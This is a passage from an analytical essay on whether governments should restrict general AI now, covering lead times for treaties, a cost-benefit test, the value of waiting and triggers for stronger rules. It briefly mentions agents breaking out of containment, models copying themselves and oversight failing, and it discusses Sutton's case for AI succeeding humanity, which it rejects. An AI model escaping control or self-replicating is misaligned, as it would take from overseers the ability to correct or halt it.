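Engineered diseases are much harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because vaccines take longer to deliver than software updates. Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and Martin mentions an Anthropic report about users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and America did not authorise one until December. Even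 a vaccine that took 100 days might come too late, because if cases doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in that time (2^20).

Better ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection of new diseases would help in an outbreak whether or not AI caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should pay for these anyway. But one of the most useful defences, having companies that make DNA refuse dangerous orders, is itself a restriction. When one successful attack could kill millions and a cure takes months, it makes sense both to limit who can get the most dangerous help and to prepare in case those limits fail.

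Resilience in this sense also offers little protection against economic obsolescence, which would come from employers replacing their staff rather than from attacks. A society would also need a secure income for people without work, and political institutions that didn't depend on their labour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be enough time to develop these. Their policy is good if they are right about the speed of change. If they are wrong, most of it would still be useful, but it would do little about the largest danger in Aguirre's argument.

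### Might obsolescence be welcome?

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work. He thinks most jobs give employers too much power over workers' lives, take up too much of workers' time and share the rewards unfairly. He wants people to spend their time on games, crafts and other pursuits they value for their own sake. He is less enthusiastic about automation outside work, because people who let machines make their decisions may stop acting for themselves.

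Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case in which machines do everything better than people, including raising children and choosing what to buy. People in that world could still have pleasure and rich experiences. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do, and keep up friendships and traditions where machines can't replace them. Haggstrom suspects that most readers' verdict on these scenarios will be closer to "yuck".

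That reaction may partly reflect what joblessness means today. Losing a job tends to make people unhappier than the lost income alone would explain, but many retired people live contentedly without work. Perhaps people suffer more from losing status and purpose that their neighbours still have than from lacking a job. If everyone stopped working, that loss might be smaller.

Still, Danaher and Bostrom make a case for economic obsolescence, and the good life they describe depends on people avoiding political obsolescence. Someone has to guarantee the income that pays for the games and crafts. Leisure would be very insecure if the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, could withdraw that income at will. The two books therefore give a reason to oppose a permanent ban on general AI, which would rule out the world Danaher and Bostrom hope for, but much less reason to oppose a delay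 that made the guarantee more secure.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes much further. He thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that succession is inevitable because no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of AI as their offspring and be proud of it.

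The claim that AI will inevitably succeed humans is doubtful. Governments have no common authority over nuclear or biological weapons either, but they have agreed on some limits. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power, as the earlier example of prisoners and guards showed. Even if succession were certain to happen eventually, people could still influence when it happened and what the successors were like.

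Sutton's comparison with children has further problems. Parents usually choose to have a child, whereas most people have had no say in whether companies build a successor. Parents also expect to keep their homes and rights when the child grows up. Above all, they know the child will have feelings and can share much of what they care about, but nobody knows whether an AI would feel anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody who could enjoy them. Such a civilisation would be a poor successor by almost any standard, however intelligent.

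Sutton's view is harder to dismiss if the successors would lead rich lives and treat people well. Someone who values all minds equally might then prefer their world to ours. But even that person has a good reason to wait until researchers know much more about which machines can have experiences and what those machines would value. A delay of a few decades would make little difference to a successor civilisation that might last millions of years, but people who had already handed over control might never be able to correct a mistake.

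## Is there reason to act now if the arrival date is unknown?

Forecasts for general AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later, so governments have to choose a policy without knowing how much time they have. Aguirre's last premise is that they must begin to impose limits now. Whether he is right depends partly on how long the limits would take to work, what people would give up under them if general AI came late, and what people could learn by waiting.

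### How long protection takes

A measure helps only if it is working before the danger arrives, so a flood wall that takes three years to build won't protect against a flood next year.

International agreements have usually taken much longer than three years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Ireland proposed the first United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate draft treaties in 1965 and identical ones in 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, more than 11 years after the Irish proposal. In the meantime, France and China tested their first bombs, and Israel secretly acquired the ability to build one.

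Enforcement took longer still. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not discover until after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger inspection powers in 1997, but each country could decide whether to accept them. The treaty probably did a lot of good anyway. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine are known to have them today.

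The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and rich countries had stopped making almost all CFCs by 1996, which was 22 years after the warning. The formal talks on the protocol, however, lasted only about nine months. A few companies made most of the gases, and they expected substitutes to become available. A few companies also make most AI chips, but nobody has a substitute for general AI that would satisfy the companies trying to build it.

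A single government can act sooner than several can reach an agreement, which is one reason the AI Futures Project suggests domestic regulation might come first. But laws are slow too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Amodei wants companies to agree on standards while legislators work because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express).

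Frightened governments can move much faster than these examples suggest. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that there are many precedents for enormous efforts when governments have the will. In early 2020, for instance, governments closed schools and borders within weeks. But even with political will, governments can't train inspectors overnight or find chips that smugglers sold years earlier.

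### A simple test

Acting now pays when

p × r × H > C

where

- p is the chance that uncontrolled general AI arrives within the lead time, before a government that waited could respond
- r is the share of that risk that acting now would remove
- H is the loss if it happens
- C is the cost of acting, in the same units as H.

If p is 10% and r is 20%, acting now removes a 2% chance of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than 50 times the cost of acting. Amodei has warned that misaligned agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $300 billion, early action would be worth up to $6 billion. That would pay for many inspectors and evaluators, but a ban on advanced AI would cost far more.

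The share of the risk that a measure removes, r, is easy to overlook. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate removes none of the risk from a system that arrives in three years, however good its terms are. A national law has a low r if foreign developers can continue without much delay.

The table applies the test to three measures, using illustrative numbers throughout. The loss is $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. General AI has a 60% chance of arriving within the lead time on the short timeline and a 10% chance on the long one. If it arrives, there is a 50% chance that people fail to control it, so p is 30% on the short timeline and 5% on the long one.

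| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected saving, short timeline | Expected saving, long timeline | Lowest p at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $0.05 trillion | 5% | $1.5 trillion | $0.25 trillion | 1% |
| Waiting period between models | $1 trillion | 10% | $3 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 10% |
| Ban | $10 trillion | 50% | $15 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 20% |

All three measures pass on the short timeline, where the ban has the largest net benefit. Only preparation passes on the long timeline, because it costs so little that it would break even by removing just 1% of the risk. People who disagree about the date could therefore both support preparation, even if they could never agree on a ban.

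Preparation includes a register of advanced chips, trained inspectors, tested methods for locating hardware, and a law specifying who may order a halt. A government could abandon most of this if general AI turned out to be far away. Remote off switches in every chip would be harder to abandon cheaply, since removing them might mean replacing the hardware.

Preparation also shortens the time needed to put later measures in place. Suppose a government would need five years to enforce a ban from scratch, but only one year if it already had the register and the inspectors. With those in place, it could decide four years later and still have the ban working by the same date. That extra time to decide may be worth more than the small risk that preparation removes directly.

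The test can't settle who should bear the losses. A delayed cure would take years of life from some patients, while different people would be spared a disaster decades later. Anyone who uses the test to argue for a ban should count those patients' lost years in C.

### Is it better to wait for more information?

"Waiting" can mean that developers delay building a more capable system or, conversely, that governments delay regulating it. Either delay might be useful because people would know more later.

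In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the first kind. They distinguish learning by doing, where people learn what a technology does by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where people learn more as time passes. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, so restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if bad news arrives.

In an invented example, an AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it now is worth 20 units, and releasing it a year later is worth 19. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a permanent loss of 100. Releasing it now is worth 8 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). Waiting a year is worth 17.1 on average (0.9 × 19) if people find out in that time whether the system is safe, because they will never release a dangerous one. If they learn nothing and release it anyway, waiting is worth only 7.1.

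Waiting is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 9% chance that people will learn during the year whether the system is dangerous. But if the system has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of learning this would have to be about 99% to justify waiting. So the prospect of irreversible harm is a reason to wait when the danger is substantial and there is something to learn, but not for every conceivable danger.

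Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that regulators cap how far a technology may advance by a given date and revise the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and even if it cares less about harm than society does. Under certain conditions, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This supports starting with an adjustable limit rather than a permanent ban. But they assume the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly, and their model includes no foreign rival who could ignore it.

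The second kind of waiting is attractive because regulations can also be hard to reverse. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) considers the sunk costs of environmental rules and the lasting benefits of preventing damage. If an AI limit forces a company to abandon a half-built data centre, repealing the limit won't recover what the company spent.

Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and largely organised it around particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Aguirre's proposed cap on computing was probably out of date within a year. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem fairly well. It first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs and provided for regular scientific reviews. Three years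 later, countries amended it to require a complete phase-out.

Climate economists have studied a similar choice. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when people learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point.

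Narayanan's view of AI resembles the case of a slowly changing climate. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases "within real organizations doing real tasks", which slows its progress. Governments would then see many of the effects before they became permanent. In the same conversation, Cotra asks whether models might transfer skills from fields where data is easy to collect, which would make experience inside each organisation matter less. For now, the fast case seems closer to the truth for the most capable models. The length of the tasks they can finish doubles every few months, and outside testers could not determine whether Astra was safe before OpenAI released it.

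The value of a delay also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control below a ceiling and also to finish within 30 months, a delay of at most 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake.

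Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take at least 17 months. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would allow both promises to be kept.

Gan proposes doing the safety research first and developing more capable models afterwards. The company's stock of chips keeps growing during the safety research. If computing quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow its original research path with one-eighth of its computing instead of half. In one version, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from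 the first two years.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these percentages show how the model behaves, not the real risk. Gan's reasoning about timing is more useful. Safety knowledge gained early can protect every later model, and a late pause can't undo risks already taken. But researchers may learn more from later models, which would favour saving some of the delay until those models exist.

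### Should tiny chances of enormous losses count?

If H is large enough, any measure passes the test. The philosophical version of this problem is called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his story, he can promise a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

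In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants to maximise human welfare would give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove an extinction risk that "would seem to be almost negligible". The sacrifice is largest when the planner cares a lot about the distant future and expects AI to make people very rich by then. Many people would take this result as a reason to distrust the method.

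If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction can justify a ban on advanced AI, a similar chance can justify racing ahead, because a ban might prevent the invention that would have saved humanity from an engineered disease. Nobody can estimate the two probabilities well enough to say which is larger.

Some lawyers accept action on weak evidence when the worst case is bad enough. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens humanity's existence. But Sunstein also says governments should choose methods that minimise costs. He criticises broader precautionary rules because action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against all serious risks would forbid both.

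The objection is sound against arguments that depend on multiplying a tiny probability by astronomical losses, but the probability that general AI will arrive isn't tiny. Even the slowest forecasts in the earlier comparison imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The chance that people would fail to control it is much harder to estimate, but after the break-ins of 2026, a figure as low as one in a billion would be hard to justify. Governments routinely act on smaller risks than these. American nuclear regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from tests of pumps and valves, however, while no comparable data exist for superintelligence.

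One way to keep speculative losses from deciding the result is to repeat the calculation with a loss of a kind that people have already experienced. Suppose the worst outcome costs $10 trillion, roughly the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic. The $50 billion preparation from the table would then save $150 billion on the short timeline but only $25 billion on the long one, half of what it cost. Someone who expects general AI to come late and rejects larger losses as speculative should therefore want a cheaper version. The ban would cost more than it saves on both timelines. The case for it depends on losses far beyond those of ordinary disasters, so its supporters need to explain why losses that large are plausible.

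### Is it enough that companies are trying?

Aguirre argues that companies' intent to build general AI is reason enough to ask whether they should, even for people who doubt that it is near. In the AI Frontiers essay, he adds that the companies are putting much more money and work into it than went into either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

This effort is some evidence, though fairly weak, that general AI is possible. Investors usually want to see a chance of success before they pay, but governments have funded fusion research for some 70 years and no commercial plant exists. Much of the money for AI also goes to data centres that serve today's customers, and those could be profitable even if nobody ever built general AI.

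The argument is more convincing when applied to responsibility. A company that says it is trying to build AGI can hardly dismiss questions about AGI as science fiction. Governments can reasonably ask it to explain what it would do if it succeeded and show its safeguards. Similarly, a funder can demand a safety review before a laboratory alters a dangerous virus, even if the experiment will probably fail. Asking takes little effort, so it passes the test for almost any value of p.

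That companies are trying to build advanced general AI is a reason to ask whether they should, but not yet a reason to stop them. In the test, their intent can raise p a little, but it is not evidence about r or C. Aguirre adds that people would never accept an unregulated race to build ever more powerful nuclear reactors. That is true, but most countries with reactors chose to license rather than ban them.

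His argument does create a problem for sceptics. Someone who is sure that companies can't build superintelligence should expect a ban on it to do almost no harm, since it would only forbid something they couldn't do anyway. The sceptic can reply that a real ban would have to restrict a proxy such as computing power, which would also restrict useful models. That is a good reason to oppose a low cap on computing power, but it gives the sceptic much less reason to oppose a rule that companies must get permission before they deliberately try to build superintelligence.

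### What could trigger stronger measures?

If governments begin with preparation, they should agree in advance on what evidence would justify going further, because a company with billions of dollars invested in a model will usually find a reason to dismiss the latest warning.

Amodei promises in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he quotes a critic who complains that the current safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. There is also a more general reason not to rely on companies' judgement. As *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out, the people best placed to learn about a technology's dangers often disagree with regulators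 about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

A trigger should therefore depend on something outsiders can check, as Gan's comparison of different rules illustrates. To enforce a waiting period, a regulator has to observe which model a company uses for research, whereas enforcing a monthly ceiling on catastrophic risk requires knowing the risk itself, which nobody can currently measure.

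Governments could cap the computing used for research if evaluators such as METR reported that AI agents were completing whole research projects that independent experts accepted, or that AI had made progress at a company several times as fast. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic in October, well below that level. A rule against publishing a model's weights would be more appropriate if the model could copy itself in realistic conditions, from raising the money to continuing to run on the new machines.

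Failures of oversight may deserve the quickest response. If evaluators could no longer work out what a model was doing, or if agents broke out again and their developer took days to notice, a regulator could halt use of the model until the developer fixed the problem. Falling pay for experienced workers across many occupations would instead be a sign of economic obsolescence, and would require changes to taxes and incomes at least as much as containment.

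The triggers should also loosen the limits automatically if research slows down or safety methods keep working on much more capable models. Otherwise, companies would have good reason to fight even a modest first step.

A trigger also has to allow for the time governments need to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can finish tasks that take a person 160 hours, or a working month. If the time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, a government that needs a year to respond must act when the horizon reaches 16 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed. A government that could respond in three months could wait until about 90 hours. Nobody knows the real danger level, but whatever it is, a government that prepares beforehand can respond faster and so can wait for much better evidence.
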